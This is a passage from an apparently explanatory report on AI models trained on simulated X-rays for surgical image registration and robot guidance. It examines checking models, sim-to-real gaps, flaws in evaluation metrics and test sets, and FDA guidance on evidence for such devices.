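| Mean clicks | 11.0 | 5.5 |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.3 |

People in the mock operating room felt that their decisions mattered more and clicked about twice as often, but their accuracy was not significantly better. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. Still, extra effort can't reveal an error if the image doesn't contain enough information to show it, as with depth in a single view.

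None of these participants had to watch a patient or handle instruments at the same time, as a surgeon must. But most were probably less familiar with X-rays than a surgeon is, so their scores may underestimate what an experienced surgeon can do.

### A second opinion from a checking model

A model trained to spot bad registrations could help the person who has to approve them. Cho, Do and colleagues (2025) built one in *Explainable AI for Collaborative Assessment of 2D/3D Registration Quality* and tested it alone and together with people. The network compares features of the X-ray and the DRR at the estimated pose, then classifies the registration as acceptable (an mTRE below 2 mm) or not.

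The study made its training examples from five DeepFluoro cadavers. For each cadaver, it collected 200 images, some real and some rendered with DeepDRR, and ran a registration program 100 times per image from different starting poses. The network was trained on four cadavers and tested on the fifth, in rotation. DeepFluoro has only 366 real images, so at least 634 of the 1,000 images must have been simulated. The study doesn't report separate scores for the real images, so it's unclear how much of the network's accuracy carries over from synthetic images to real ones.

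The model was right in 76% of cases:

| | Model accepts | Model rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Registration is acceptable | 22.6% | 5.1% |
| Registration is off by 2 mm or more | 18.8% | 53.4% |

About 72% of the registrations were bad, so a rule that rejected everything would have been right that often. The most important errors are the bad registrations that the model accepted. It accepted 41.4% of all registrations, including 18.8% of the total that were off by 2 mm or more, so about 45% of those it accepted were wrong. This share would be lower in a system that fails less often, but a surgeon couldn't rely on the model's approval here.

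In the user study, five people with engineering backgrounds judged 12 registrations in each of three conditions: without help, with the model's answer, and with its answer and an explanation. The explanation consisted of a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the answer and a conformal prediction set. The model counted as certain if the set contained only "accept" or only "reject", and as uncertain if it contained both.

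| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 76% |
| People alone | 55% |
| People with the model's answer | 71% |
| People with the answer and an explanation | 68% |

Cho and colleagues showed participants equal numbers of the four outcomes listed in the earlier table, then weighted their scores by how often each outcome occurs in the full test set. This makes the scores sensitive to single answers. If each of the five participants saw three examples of each outcome, the group gave 15 answers on bad registrations that the model had correctly rejected. Together, these answers carry 53.4% of the weight, so one of them changes the score by 3.6 percentage points. The difference between 71% and 68% is smaller than that, so the study can't show whether explanations help or harm. The improvement from 55% to 71% is larger, but it also comes from only five people.

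The clearest finding is that people did well when the model's answer was right but struggled to overrule it when it was wrong. Explanations helped slightly with some of the model's errors, but they also made people rate the model as more trustworthy and helpful. In an operating room, a surgeon who trusts the check more may look less closely at a registration it has wrongly passed.

The 2 mm limit affects all of these results. Cho and colleagues note that the accuracy required for spinal screws ranges from 0 to 3.8 mm, depending on where the screw goes. A registration that this model correctly accepts could still be too inaccurate for the narrowest parts of the spine.

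### What each check misses

The table compares three kinds of check for errors that DRR-based systems can make. Most entries follow from how the checks work, not from tests.

| Error | Uncertainty estimate from the network | Stability when a view is added | Person viewing the overlay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search stops at a wrong pose | Misses it, because the estimate describes the starting pose | Usually catches it | Catches it if the outlines are clearly apart |
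| Depth error in a single view | Catches it only if the bound reflects true 3D errors on real images | Catches it if the new angle is wide enough | Usually misses it |
| Shift by one vertebra | Catches it only if the network's answers vary between levels | May miss it, because the shift can fit both views | Catches it if the sacrum or ribs are visible to count from |
| Error in the CT segmentation | Misses it | Often misses it | Catches it only if an outline visibly leaves the bone |
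| Wrong source-to-detector distance | Misses it | May miss it, because every view uses the same distance | Usually misses it |

Combining a person with a stability check works better than using two checks of the same kind, because a person can count vertebrae and the software can detect a change in depth. Neither is well suited to finding the last two errors. For those, the team needs information that doesn't depend on the same segmentation or C-arm settings. For example, an X-ray of metal beads with known spacing would reveal a wrong distance before the operation begins.

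## What happens when these models drive a larger task?

When software acts on a model's output, an error can move the C-arm to a poor view or make a robot push an instrument in the wrong direction. The next X-ray shows the result, and the system can then correct the mistake if the image comes in time and the model interprets it properly. Researchers have tested such systems mostly in simulation, on stored X-rays and in plastic models of the body, with a few trials in live animals.

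### Moving the C-arm to a standard view

Kausch, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Toward automatic C-arm positioning for standard projections in orthopedic surgery*, tried to replace the technician's trial and error with two networks that need no CT scan of the patient. The first takes one X-ray from up to about 30° away from the target view and predicts how far to rotate the C-arm about three axes and shift it in two directions. After the C-arm moves and takes another X-ray, the second network makes a finer correction. Both networks were trained on DeepDRR images generated from scans of 47 patients for the lower back and 81 to 109 cases for the hip.

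In simulation, this sequence worked better than a single prediction or the same network applied repeatedly. The largest errors came mostly from particular patients, such as those with arthrosis or obesity.

The test on real images used stored X-rays of both hips of four cadavers, excluding one dataset that contained a metal implant. The researchers gave the first network an X-ray within its working range, moved a simulated C-arm as the network predicted, and rendered the new view from a 3D scan. Most of the rendered views looked like the reference views, but one failed because the femoral head was barely visible in the X-ray. The correction step was not tested on real images because the second network needs a real X-ray from the position the first one chooses, and nobody had taken any.

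A view that looks right is also weak evidence of a correct angle. In the same cadavers, the views surgeons set by hand were on average 25° from the reference direction for the front view and 15° for the side view. The hand-set and reference views still looked very similar, and experts generally accept both. A surgeon may not mind the difference, but a drill path that software calculated from the assumed angle would be badly wrong.

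Kausch, Thomas and colleagues later added simulated wires and screws to the training images in *C-arm positioning for standard projections during spinal implant placement*. *C-arm Guidance* (2025) describes a model for stroke treatment that learned to classify 20 landmarks from simulated X-rays. Its developers have not yet tested it on clinical fluoroscopy, and Arrabi and colleagues likewise tested their positioning system only on digitally reconstructed radiographs (DRRs).

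### Recognising the stage of an operation

A C-arm that moves by itself also needs a way to determine which view the surgeon wants next. Phase recognition could provide this, but the model by Killeen and colleagues identified the phase correctly only about two-thirds of the time on a cadaver, so a C-arm that followed it would often move into position for the wrong step.

Another X-ray wouldn't necessarily correct the mistake. The model learned to confuse wires with screws from the simulated operations it was trained on, so it could easily give the same answer for the next image of the same wire.

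### Steering a cannula into the spine

In vertebroplasty, a surgeon pushes a hollow tube (cannula) through a pedicle into a fractured vertebra and injects cement. According to *3D path planning for robot-assisted vertebroplasty from arbitrary Bi-plane X-ray*, doctors don't need a CT scan to diagnose these fractures, so there is often no scan to guide a robot.

In *Investigating Robot Control Policy Learning for Autonomous X-ray-guided Spine Procedures* (2025), Klitzner, Inigo and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University trained a policy, a network that outputs the next movement, to work from front and side X-rays alone. They simulated 7,390 cannula insertions in DeepDRR images of 252 people, trained the policy to imitate about 5,170 of them, and kept 739 for testing. They counted an insertion as acceptable if the cannula stayed inside the bone or broke through its surface by no more than 2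 mm.

| Test | Insertions | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, not used in training | 739 | 68.5% |
| Simulated, from scans of people with fractures | 962 | 49.2% |
| Real X-rays with a simulated cannula | 66 | 34.8% |

Even the first figure may be optimistic. The researchers split the insertions at random, and each person contributed about 29, so the policy had probably trained on other vertebrae from many of the people in the test set. Most of the failures were large, with the cannula ending up at least 6 mm outside the bone or missing the pedicle in 23.8% of the simulated insertions.

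The researchers had only two pairs of real X-rays, each showing four vertebrae. They ran the policy 80 times and left out 14 runs in which it never began an insertion. If those count as failures, the success rate is 29%. They graded the real-image runs by eye in the two views but measured the simulated ones in 3D, so the drop from 68.5% doesn't measure the sim-to-real gap exactly. They also had to align and scale the images by hand, and the right pedicles were hard to see.

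Software drew the cannula onto the X-ray exactly where the policy had sent it, with no robot motion or resistance from bone, so mechanical errors did not contribute to the drop. The failures came from how the policy interpreted the images and chose its movements. In 22.7% of the 66 runs, it began an acceptable insertion and then pushed too far after small changes in the cannula's pose. Training didn't include domain randomization, so this obvious remedy is still untested.

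The policy received a new pair of images at every step, for up to 200 steps per run. A single insertion could therefore require up to 400 X-rays, about three times the median of 132 that Xiang cites for an iliosacral screw. Klitzner and colleagues regard the radiation as a major obstacle to this use of the policy. A real robot would probably have to take several steps between images.

### How an error grows between images

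Suppose a robot steers a needle 50 mm through soft tissue in ten steps of 5 mm. In every image, the model places the planned path 0.5 mm too far to the left. It also misjudges the needle's direction by 3°, which sends the tip further left, and the tissue bends the needle another 0.1 mm to the left at each step. After n steps without a new image, the tip is off by

e = b + n × (s × sin θ + m)

where b is the 0.5 mm error in the path, s is the step length, θ is the error in direction and m is the bending. Each step adds 5 × sin 3° = 0.26 mm from the image error and 0.1 mm from the mechanics, or 0.36 mm in total.

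When a new image arrives, the software measures how far the tip is from the path and steers it back. This removes the accumulated drift, including the part caused by bending. But the model still puts the path in the wrong place, so the tip returns to an error of 0.5 mm.

| After step | Image at the start only | Image before steps 1 and 6 | Image before every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 mm | 0.9 mm | 0.9 mm |
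| 5 | 2.3 mm | 2.3 mm | 0.9 mm |
| 6 | 2.7 mm | 0.9 mm | 0.9 mm |
| 10 | 4.1 mm | 2.3 mm | 0.9 mm |

To keep the error below 2 mm, the robot needs a new image at least every four steps. If the errors varied at random, they would partly cancel out, and ten steps would typically add about 1.1 mm instead of 3.6 mm.

The example assumes that the drift is visible and that the needle can return to the path. If the needle drifts in depth, a single view barely shows it. If a cannula has already broken through the wall of a pedicle, an accurate image comes too late to prevent the damage.

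Software can also estimate the drift between images and request an X-ray when the estimate becomes too uncertain. *A Belief-State World Model for Catheter Navigation under Sparse Fluoroscopy* (2026) explores this with a mechanical simulation of a catheter, in which contact with the vessel wall, friction and imprecise movements add error. The approach works only if the software's stated uncertainty stays accurate as images become rarer. The evidence so far comes from a simulated flat vessel, with no real fluoroscopy.

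### Tracking a tiny device in an artery

MicroSyn-X, the system in *Synthetic X‑ray‑driven tracking and control of miniature medical devices*, instead uses near-continuous images. A robot arm moves a magnet outside the body to pull or turn a tiny device inside a vessel, while a network finds the device in the fluoroscopic video. The network's output guides real movement, whereas Gao and colleagues had only tested whether a network could find their flexible robot in an image.

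The training images are composites, not DRRs. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, was trained on fewer than 20 real X-rays of each kind of tissue and then produced new backgrounds. Software pasted devices onto these backgrounds at random positions, sizes and contrast levels, which gave an exact outline for every device. The images of stent-like devices came from real X-rays of the device alone, and the droplets of magnetic liquid were computer-drawn shapes.

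On real video, the network trained on synthetic images found the stent-like devices more accurately than one trained on real still images. For the droplets, the two networks scored similarly on a loose measure of overlap, but the synthetic-trained network scored higher on a strict one. However, the developers made the test labels by running the synthetic-trained network and keeping its outlines wherever an expert agreed, which gives that network an advantage, especially on the strict measure.

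The system guided devices through phantoms and pig tissue, then through arteries in a live rabbit and a live rat. In the rat, blood flow carried the device part of the way, and the spine continuously covered it in the image. The animal tests used a device 0.55 mm wide, with a suture attached as a safeguard.

Several features stop tracking errors from building up. The software rejects a detection if the device is the wrong size, jumps too far between frames or appears too far from the middle of the vessel. It fills short gaps by predicting the device's motion and searches the whole image if it loses the device. The operator approves each movement, and the robot advances only 1 to 2 mm before the next command.

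Delays add little error because the device moves slowly. A new frame takes about 33 milliseconds, finding the device takes 22, and the robot responds within 112 milliseconds of approval. At the maximum speed of 1.5 mm per second, the device moves about 0.25 mm in the combined time. The results are good evidence that synthetic training can support slow, supervised movement, but they don't show how the system would perform without the operator or in a human body, which is much thicker than a rat's.

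### From 81% to 23% in a plastic model

Frequent images don't help a policy that can't recover from its mistakes. In *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions*, Fischer, Robertshaw and colleagues (2026) tested a policy that steers a guidewire from the aorta into an artery in the neck, part of the route to a clot in the brain. The policy reached the target in 81% of simulated attempts, but in only 23% of 200 attempts in a 3D-printed phantom under real fluoroscopy.

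Synthetic X-rays don't explain this drop, because the policy never receives an image. Separate software finds three points near the tip of the guidewire in the fluoroscopic video. The policy receives their coordinates, the target's location, the wire's earlier positions and the policy's last action. It learned by trial and error in a mechanical simulation of wires and vessels, without any DRRs. The phantom also reproduced the anatomy used in training, so unfamiliar vessels don't explain the drop either.

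That leaves tracking errors, friction, delays and other differences between the simulated and the real wire. Fischer and colleagues suggest that these small errors add up over the roughly 425 mm route. We can't tell from the 23% success rate how much each contributes. Since the phantom is translucent, researchers could track the wire with an ordinary camera and give the policy those positions instead. If the success rate stayed near 23%, X-ray tracking would not be the main problem.

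The same policy did much better when clinicians shared control. Eleven radiologists and two medical students took part:

| Who controls the guidewire | Success |
|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 100% |
| Person, through the robot | 95% |
| Person, who can switch the AI on and off at any time | 97% |
| AI for one fixed section, person for the rest | 92% |
| Person turns the wire, AI moves it forwards and back | 38% |
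| AI alone | 23% |

The success rate was also between 92% and 97% when the AI turned the wire and the person moved it forwards and back. The person could then wait at a fork until the tip pointed the right way. When the roles were reversed, the AI could push the wire forward before the person had finished turning it, and the failures occurred when this trapped the wire in the wrong branch. Being able to stop the forward movement seems to have mattered more than sharing the work.

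The results don't show that the AI helped. People using the robot without AI succeeded almost as often as people using the best shared mode, and none of the shared modes was significantly faster. If the two modes in which the AI took over completely had equal numbers of runs, each had 39, so the difference between 97% and 95% success is about one run. People mainly made up for the policy's failures, and they did so in a phantom, with no blood flow and no patient to look after.

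A policy can also learn some of this recovery. Barnes, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Soft Robotic Endovascular Navigation via Imitation Learning*, trained one to steer a soft robot 5 mm wide through flat, 3D-printed vessels. They made overhead camera images resemble fluoroscopy, so this test doesn't involve DRRs either. Some demonstrations began with the robot in the wrong branch or past the target. They also let an early version of the policy run until it failed, steered the robot back by hand, and added those rescues to the training data.

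In vessels with new shapes, the policy succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts when trained with the recovery examples and 4 of 18 without them. Part of the improvement may come from having more demonstrations. Still, a policy trained only on correct insertions has no example of what to do once it has drifted off course, even if the next image shows the error clearly.

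## Which tests show that a model works on real intraoperative images?

The most convincing test is to run the finished model on real images of many new patients, at a hospital that had no part in its development, and compare its estimated poses with reference poses obtained by an independent method. Most published models have been tested less rigorously.

### What researchers test on now

Borghesi and colleagues reviewed 41 registration studies, 30 of which trained their models on synthetic data alone. Twenty-two of the 41 gave numerical results on real clinical images, and another five showed such images only as examples. The other 14 tested only on synthetic data or on phantoms, which in this review include both physical models of the body and cadavers. Only eight studies reported a capture range.

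The figures are worse for models trained on synthetic radiographs. Twenty-four of the 41 studies use X-rays, and 18 of those trained their models only on synthetic data. Six of the 18 reported measurements on real images of patients or volunteers. Of the other 12, two measured accuracy on phantoms or cadavers, two showed real images without measuring anything, and eight tested only on synthetic images. The review searched only PubMed, which includes only some conference papers, so the shares may differ across the field.

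### From simulation to the operating room

The table runs from the weakest evidence about surgery to the strongest.

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| DRRs of people left out of training | The model copes with new anatomy | Whether it works on any real image |
| Phantoms | It works with a real C-arm | Soft tissue, disease and differences between people |
| Cadavers | It works on real anatomy, with markers as a reference if needed | Breathing, blood flow and usually the surgery itself |
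| Archived patient images | It copes with disease, implants and operators' habits | The many images that nobody saved |
| A second hospital or C-arm | It doesn't depend on one machine or one team's settings | Cases missing from that collection too |
| Prospective use | It works on every case as it arrives | Rare failures, unless the study is large |

The other tests are still needed even after a test near the bottom. Only DRRs have an exact reference pose, including depth. Cadaver studies are best for isolating a single cause of error, as in the matched experiment on the look of the images.

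A DRR test is especially easy when the method being tested compares the image with DRRs from the same renderer, because the two match perfectly at the correct pose. A real X-ray never matches a DRR perfectly. *Learning Dense 2D-3D Correspondence for X-ray-to-CT Registration of Knee Bones* tested a DiffDRR search in this way. The search had almost no error when it started at the correct pose, but succeeded in only 19% of cases when it started 5° and 5 mm away. The near-zero error is weak evidence of accuracy on a patient, but the low success rate is informative because the search usually failed even with perfect images.

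Some public benchmarks have the same limitation. PENGWIN, a 2024 competition to outline the fragments of broken pelvises, used simulated X-rays for both training and testing, so a high rank is evidence that a model can handle new fractures in simulation.

A test on real images can also be too easy. Some C-arms can build a 3D scan from their own X-rays. If researchers then register those same X-rays to that scan, the patient can't have moved between the two. Gopalakrishnan points out that many earlier test sets had this flaw, while DeepFluoro and the Ljubljana set don't.

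Archived patient images are a biased sample because hospitals rarely keep the ones that guided the procedure. Researchers then exclude more images because they have no CT scan of the patient or can't establish a reference pose.

A second dataset is useful even if the model never trained on the first, because developers often choose settings by looking at test results. For DiffPose, Gopalakrishnan compared seven ways to score the match between the X-ray and the DRR, all on the DeepFluoro images. Success rates ranged from 0% to 87%, and the 87% is the paper's main result. With the same settings, DiffPose succeeded on 85% of images in the Ljubljana set. This result is less affected by the choice of settings, although it comes from only 20 images.

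In a prospective study, researchers fix the model and the definition of success first, then include every eligible patient. They can protect patients by recording the model's answers without showing them to the surgeon. They also count problems that tests on saved images miss, such as missing C-arm settings or an answer that arrives too late. Refinement in xvr, for example, adds one to eight seconds. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tested xvr on 75 people in total, and they say it next needs testing in larger groups and prospective pilot studies.

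### Two knee studies from 2026

Two recent studies of the knee are easy to misread because both combine real images with DRRs, in different ways.

*Learning Dense 2D-3D Correspondence for X-ray-to-CT Registration of Knee Bones* reports its main results on DRRs of eight patients, using a model trained on CT scans of 758 others. For the thigh bone, the median mTRE was 6.5 mm with one view and 2.4 mm with two. Most of the single-view error was in depth (6.3 mm), with only 1.3 mm parallel to the detector. The model did as well on new patients as on those it had trained on, so unfamiliar anatomy did not cause the errors.

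On the study's 49 real X-rays of 26 patients, the median error parallel to the detector was 9.4 mm, about seven times the error on synthetic images. Training the image network further on real X-rays reduced this to 4.6 mm on images left out of that training. The comparison is not exact, because the study's usual way of calculating the pose proved unreliable on single real images and the study also tried a search over poses. The paper calls the real-image test a feasibility study and states that the accuracy is not yet good enough for clinical use.

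A more realistic synthetic test did not predict this. The main DRRs showed the thigh bone alone, so the study also tested DRRs that included the surrounding soft tissue and neighbouring bones. The share of correct matches between pixels and points in the CT scan fell from 83% to 48%, yet the median mTRE hardly changed (6.8 mm with the extra tissue, 7.4 mm without). Since mTRE here is mostly depth error, it could have missed some loss of accuracy parallel to the detector.

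In *Pose-aware deep perceptual similarity for iterative 2D/3D registration of knee joints*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used real fluoroscopy for both training and testing. They trained a network to score how well a DRR matches a fluoroscopic image, using recordings of 22 people standing, squatting and bending their knees. They also tested it on a second imaging system that had supplied no training images. The second system's images were noisier, and its detector was about 1,870 mm from the source, compared with 960 mm in the first. On both systems, the learned score had a clearer optimum near the reference pose than standard scores did.

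This is good but limited evidence that the score works on a different machine. None of the recordings came from an operation. Wang and colleagues could annotate only a few images from the second system with high confidence, and those were probably among the clearer ones. They varied the pose by at most 10 mm and 10°, a range based on how far a knee moves between video frames. The results therefore apply to tracking a bone whose position is already roughly known, whereas a model that has to find the pelvis from scratch often starts several centimetres away.

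### Where the reference pose comes from

For a real X-ray, someone has to work out the pose afterwards, and errors in that reference limit what a test can detect.

Markers that are visible in both the scan and the X-ray give the most independent reference. The Ljubljana set used them, and Jecklin and colleagues used them in spine cadavers. Few patients have such markers, so researchers need another method for most clinical images.

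One option is to mark the same anatomical points in the X-ray and the CT scan and calculate the pose from the pairs. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues did this for 122 hospital X-rays, which took clinicians more than 40 hours, or about 20 minutes per image. These reference poses don't depend on how well a DRR matches the X-ray, so they don't share the errors of the refinement step. However, small marking errors can cause larger errors in depth. If the marks make a skull 150 mm wide look 0.5 mm too wide, the calculation places it about 2.3 mm too close to a source 700 mm away. Using more points reduces this error.

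A person can also shift and rotate the CT model over the X-ray until it fits. Both knee studies used references made this way. Borghesi and colleagues describe a spinal surgery example in which a network's poses differed from those one physician chose by 1.82 mm and 2.81°. We can't tell from these figures alone how much of the difference was the physician's error.

Finally, registration software can supply the reference, as it did for DeepFluoro. If the tested method works in a similar way, it may make the same mistakes, and the test won't reveal them. For example, if the C-arm's image processing makes bones look slightly too large, two programs that match DRRs to the image will both tend to place the bone too close to the source. Their results will agree, and a method that finds the true depth will appear wrong.

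For typical (root mean square) errors, the relation is

measured² = method² + reference² − 2ρ × method × reference

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors, from −1 to 1. If the method and the reference are each off by 1 mm and their errors are unrelated, the measured error is 1.4 mm. If ρ is 0.9, it is only 0.45 mm. The same method would look three times as accurate, just because the reference shares its errors. Sub-millimetre results on DeepFluoro therefore show close agreement with another registration program, which isn't quite the same as accuracy in the body.

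Training can have the same effect. Borghesi and colleagues note that random errors in training labels mostly average out, but the network learns systematic ones. Wang and colleagues trained their network to give the best score to a DRR at the pose chosen by trained annotators. If those annotators usually placed the knee slightly too deep, the network would learn the same error and still score well when tested against their poses. Several experienced people reviewed each alignment to limit such errors, and Wang and colleagues treat the resulting poses as a reference, not as absolute ground truth.

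### The same registrations can score 41% or 95%

A success rate depends on where researchers measure the error and how much error they allow. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues scored two methods on DeepFluoro in several ways: xvr after fine-tuning, and the landmark network followed by an xReg search.

| What counts as a success | xvr | Landmark network and xReg |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 mm between points projected into the image | 93.9% | 59.9% |
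| Below 1 mm between projected points placed on the detector in 3D | 69.1% | 20.2% |
| mTRE below 1 mm in the body | 40.9% | About 3% |
| mTRE of 10 mm or less in the body | 95.0% | 80.1% |

The first three rows differ largely because depth errors barely show in the image. xvr does better in every row, but it succeeds about 14 times as often with a limit of 1 mm in the body and only 1.2 times as often with a limit of 10 mm.

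Researchers set different error limits. Gopalakrishnan takes 1 mm from guidelines of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. *4D Virtual Imaging Platform for Dynamic Joint Assessment* (2025) uses 1.5 mm, because surgeons planning a knee replacement rarely need to correct errors smaller than that. *Learning Dense 2D-3D Correspondence for X-ray-to-CT Registration of Knee Bones* allows 5 mm.

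*Metric-Driven Learning of Correspondence Weighting for 2-D/3-D Image Registration* (2018) allows an error of 2 mm but measures it differently, as the distance from each true point to the ray through its estimated position in the image. Depth errors have little effect on this distance. For a point 30 mm from the central ray and 700 mm from the source, a depth error of 20 mm adds less than 0.9 mm, so a vertebra placed 20 mm off in depth could still count as a success.

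The choice of points matters too. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues warn that people tend to mark landmarks with a distinctive shape and good contrast. Registration may be more accurate at these landmarks than in unmarked parts of the bone.

### Did DiffPose succeed twice as often as its successor?

On DeepFluoro, Chen and Kong report a sub-millimetre success rate of 83.1% for DiffPose, while Gopalakrishnan and colleagues first reported 44.0% for its successor, xvr, and later 40.9%. The two systems work in similar ways, so it would be surprising if the newer one succeeded only about half as often.

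The two original papers use the name mTRE for different measurements, which explains much of the difference in reported results. The DiffPose paper measures the distance between landmarks after projecting them onto the detector, and reports a success rate of 87%. The xvr paper measures the distance between landmarks in the body. Both papers also tested some of the same older methods on DeepFluoro, so we can check this explanation. The table shows the share of images with an error below 1 mm.

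| Method | DiffPose paper | xvr paper, in the image | xvr paper, in the body |
|---|---|---|---|
| xReg from a fixed view | 20% | 18.2% | Below 1% |
| xReg guided by detected landmarks | 69% | 53.6% | Below 2% |
| Differentiable renderer from a fixed view | 37% | 10.8% | 7.6% |
| Patient-specific network with refinement | 87% (DiffPose) | 93.4% (xvr) | 41.4% (xvr) |

For both versions of xReg, the DiffPose paper's figures are far closer to the xvr paper's results measured in the image than to those measured in the body. The third row fits this pattern less well, probably because the two papers ran that search with different settings. Even so, the definitions explain most of the difference between DiffPose's 87% and xvr's 41%.

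The meaning of the 83.1% is less certain. Chen and Kong describe mTRE as the distance between target points moved by the estimated pose and by the reference pose, which is the 3D definition. But their figure for DiffPose is close to its original result, which measured error in the image, and about twice what its successor achieved with error measured in the body. Chen and Kong most likely measured error in the image too, although only their code could confirm it. The 84.7% they report for their own method therefore isn't evidence that it is twice as reliable as xvr.

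The published formulas don't settle the matter. The DiffPose paper's formula takes the square root of the sum of the squared landmark errors and divides it by the number of landmarks. Taken literally, it would give √14/14 = 0.27 mm instead of 1 mm for 14 landmarks that are each 1 mm off. The text describes an ordinary average, so this is probably loose notation. The xvr paper writes its formulas in a similar way.

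### Why 366 images are not 366 tests

A model that never fails in a small study may still fail often in practice. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the upper 95% limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Patients without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 10 | 26% |
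| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

DeepFluoro includes only six cadavers, and the Ljubljana set only ten patients. With so few subjects, even a perfect result on either set would be consistent with a failure rate that no surgeon would accept. Any upper limit on the failure rate calculated from these results also assumes that the subjects resemble the patients the model will be used on, and six elderly cadavers with intact hips don't represent people with fractures.

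DeepFluoro's images of one cadaver share the same bones, CT scan and hand-placed landmarks. If an unusual pelvis or an error in its scan causes one failure, it will probably cause others. Putting all 366 images into the formula would treat each one as a separate test and make the limit too low, at 0.8%.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent tests a grouped sample is worth:

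effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

N is the number of images, m is the average number per cadaver (61 in DeepFluoro), and ρ is how strongly results from the same cadaver correlate, from 0 to 1. DeepFluoro's 366 images are equivalent to about 52 independent tests if ρ is 0.1, and about 12 if ρ is 0.5. If ρ is 1, meaning all images of a cadaver succeed or fail together, the images are equivalent to only six tests. Researchers can estimate ρ only if they analyze each cadaver's results separately.

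Repeating a test on the same anatomy has the same weakness. *Metric-Driven Learning of Correspondence Weighting for 2-D/3-D Image Registration* runs 600 registrations per vertebra from random starting poses. This is a good way to measure capture range, but it adds no new patients.

Pooled results also give more weight to the cadavers with the most images. Two of DeepFluoro's six cadavers supply 215 of its 366 images. A method that succeeded on every image of those two and failed on every image of the other four would still have a pooled success rate of 59%.

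In the DiffPose paper, Gopalakrishnan reports that the landmark-guided search succeeded on 69% of all images, but its median error was around 10 mm on three of the six cadavers. The method worked well for some cadavers and poorly for others, but a surgeon who read only the 69% might expect it to fail occasionally on any patient.

### What a convincing report contains

- The source of every training and test image, with results on real images kept apart from results on DRRs.
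- The method behind the reference poses, and an estimate of their error that doesn't come from similar registration software.
- A final test on a hospital or C-arm that the developers didn't use to choose any settings.
- Errors in the body as well as in the image, with depth shown separately and the chosen points and limit stated.
- The 95th percentile and the largest error, as well as the median.
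- Results for each patient, and confidence intervals based on the number of patients instead of images.
- The starting errors from which the search succeeded, covering the range expected in the operating room.
- A count of failures by cause, such as metal, an unusual view, moved bones or the wrong vertebra.
- The share of cases that the system declined and the share that the researchers excluded beforehand. A system that declines 40% of images and is right on 98% of the rest gives a correct answer for only 59% of them.

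## What must a manufacturer show, and what is known about devices in use?

Regulators in the United States and the European Union let manufacturers train surgical models on synthetic images, as long as the finished device is safe and does what its maker claims. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has written detailed recommendations on the evidence manufacturers should provide, but they were still a draft in October 2026. The EU's specific rules on training data won't apply to medical devices until August 2028. In the US, the public sees only a small part of what manufacturers submit, so it can be hard to find out whether a device on the market was trained on digitally reconstructed radiographs (DRRs).

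### What FDA recommends

FDA's draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), covers AI-enabled devices from design to use in hospitals. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists the final version among the agency's top priorities for the following 12 months. The final version won't be binding either. In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, and manufacturers can take another approach if it meets the law.

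The evidence a manufacturer needs depends partly on its route to market. In a 510(k) submission, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. De Novo requests are for new types of device with low or moderate risk, and the riskiest devices need premarket approval. FDA can accept an AI-enabled device as equivalent to one without AI if both have the same intended use and the AI raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. A network that aligns X-rays with a CT scan could therefore reach the market through a 510(k) comparison with classical registration software.

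Manufacturers who support a submission with synthetic data should explain how they generated the data and why the data suit the purpose. For DRRs, that would include the renderer, the source scans, the range of poses and the random changes to the images. FDA defines synthetic data as artificially created data, for example from computer simulation, that generally contain no real information about individuals. DRRs fit the first part but not the second, because they show a real person's bones. A manufacturer would be unwise to omit the explanation on that ground, since FDA also asks about data synthesis, augmentation and pretrained models.

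If the training and test data differ, the manufacturer should point out the differences and justify them. A company that trains on DRRs and tests on real X-rays would therefore have to address the sim-to-real gap. FDA also warns that models can learn features specific to one scanner, and that such errors are hard to find when the test data have the same features. The same problem arises when a model is tested on DRRs from the renderer that made its training data.

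The agency's other recommendations for test data are stricter than common research practice. DeepFluoro, a dataset of cadaver images used in many published studies, would fall well short of them as the main test of a commercial device, though its makers never intended it for that.

| What FDA recommends | What DeepFluoro offers |
|---|---|
| Several clinical sites, for example at least three in different parts of the US | One collection of six cadavers |
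| Results for each type of imaging equipment | One model of C-arm |
| Patients like those who will be treated | Mostly elderly donors, with no hip fractures or implants |
| A description of the uncertainty in the reference | Poses from registration software, which researchers checked by eye |
| Test data kept away from the developers | Public images that researchers have used to compare settings |

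In general, the test sites should also differ from the sites that supplied the development data. Manufacturers that use foreign data need to compare the patients and medical practice with those in the US. FDA may want a higher proportion of US data for an AI-enabled device than for a traditional one.

These recommendations still allow weak evidence. A manufacturer needs only a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup, not enough for a statistical test, unless it makes a claim about that subgroup. It could report results for three brands of C-arm with ten patients each, and even if the device succeeded on every patient, its true failure rate on any one brand could still be high.

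Test images should go through only the processing that the device will apply in use. Jecklin and colleagues painted over the steel balls in their cadaver X-rays. That was sensible in an experiment, but a manufacturer would have to justify it in a submission, because no one will retouch a patient's X-ray this way during surgery.

### Models that change after approval

The FDA asks how the version a manufacturer tested differs from the one it releases. This is hard to answer for a patient-specific model, because the final network doesn't exist until the patient's scan arrives. Before then, the manufacturer can only test the training procedure on many patients and show how much the resulting networks vary.

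Separate FDA guidance covers changes that a manufacturer plans before release, such as retraining a model for a new C-arm. The current, final version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The agency reviews the plan together with the device, so the manufacturer doesn't have to seek permission for each change made under the plan. A developer who fine-tunes a network for every patient would benefit from asking the agency early whether each new network counts as a planned change or as normal operation of the same device.

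### When the simulation is part of the evidence

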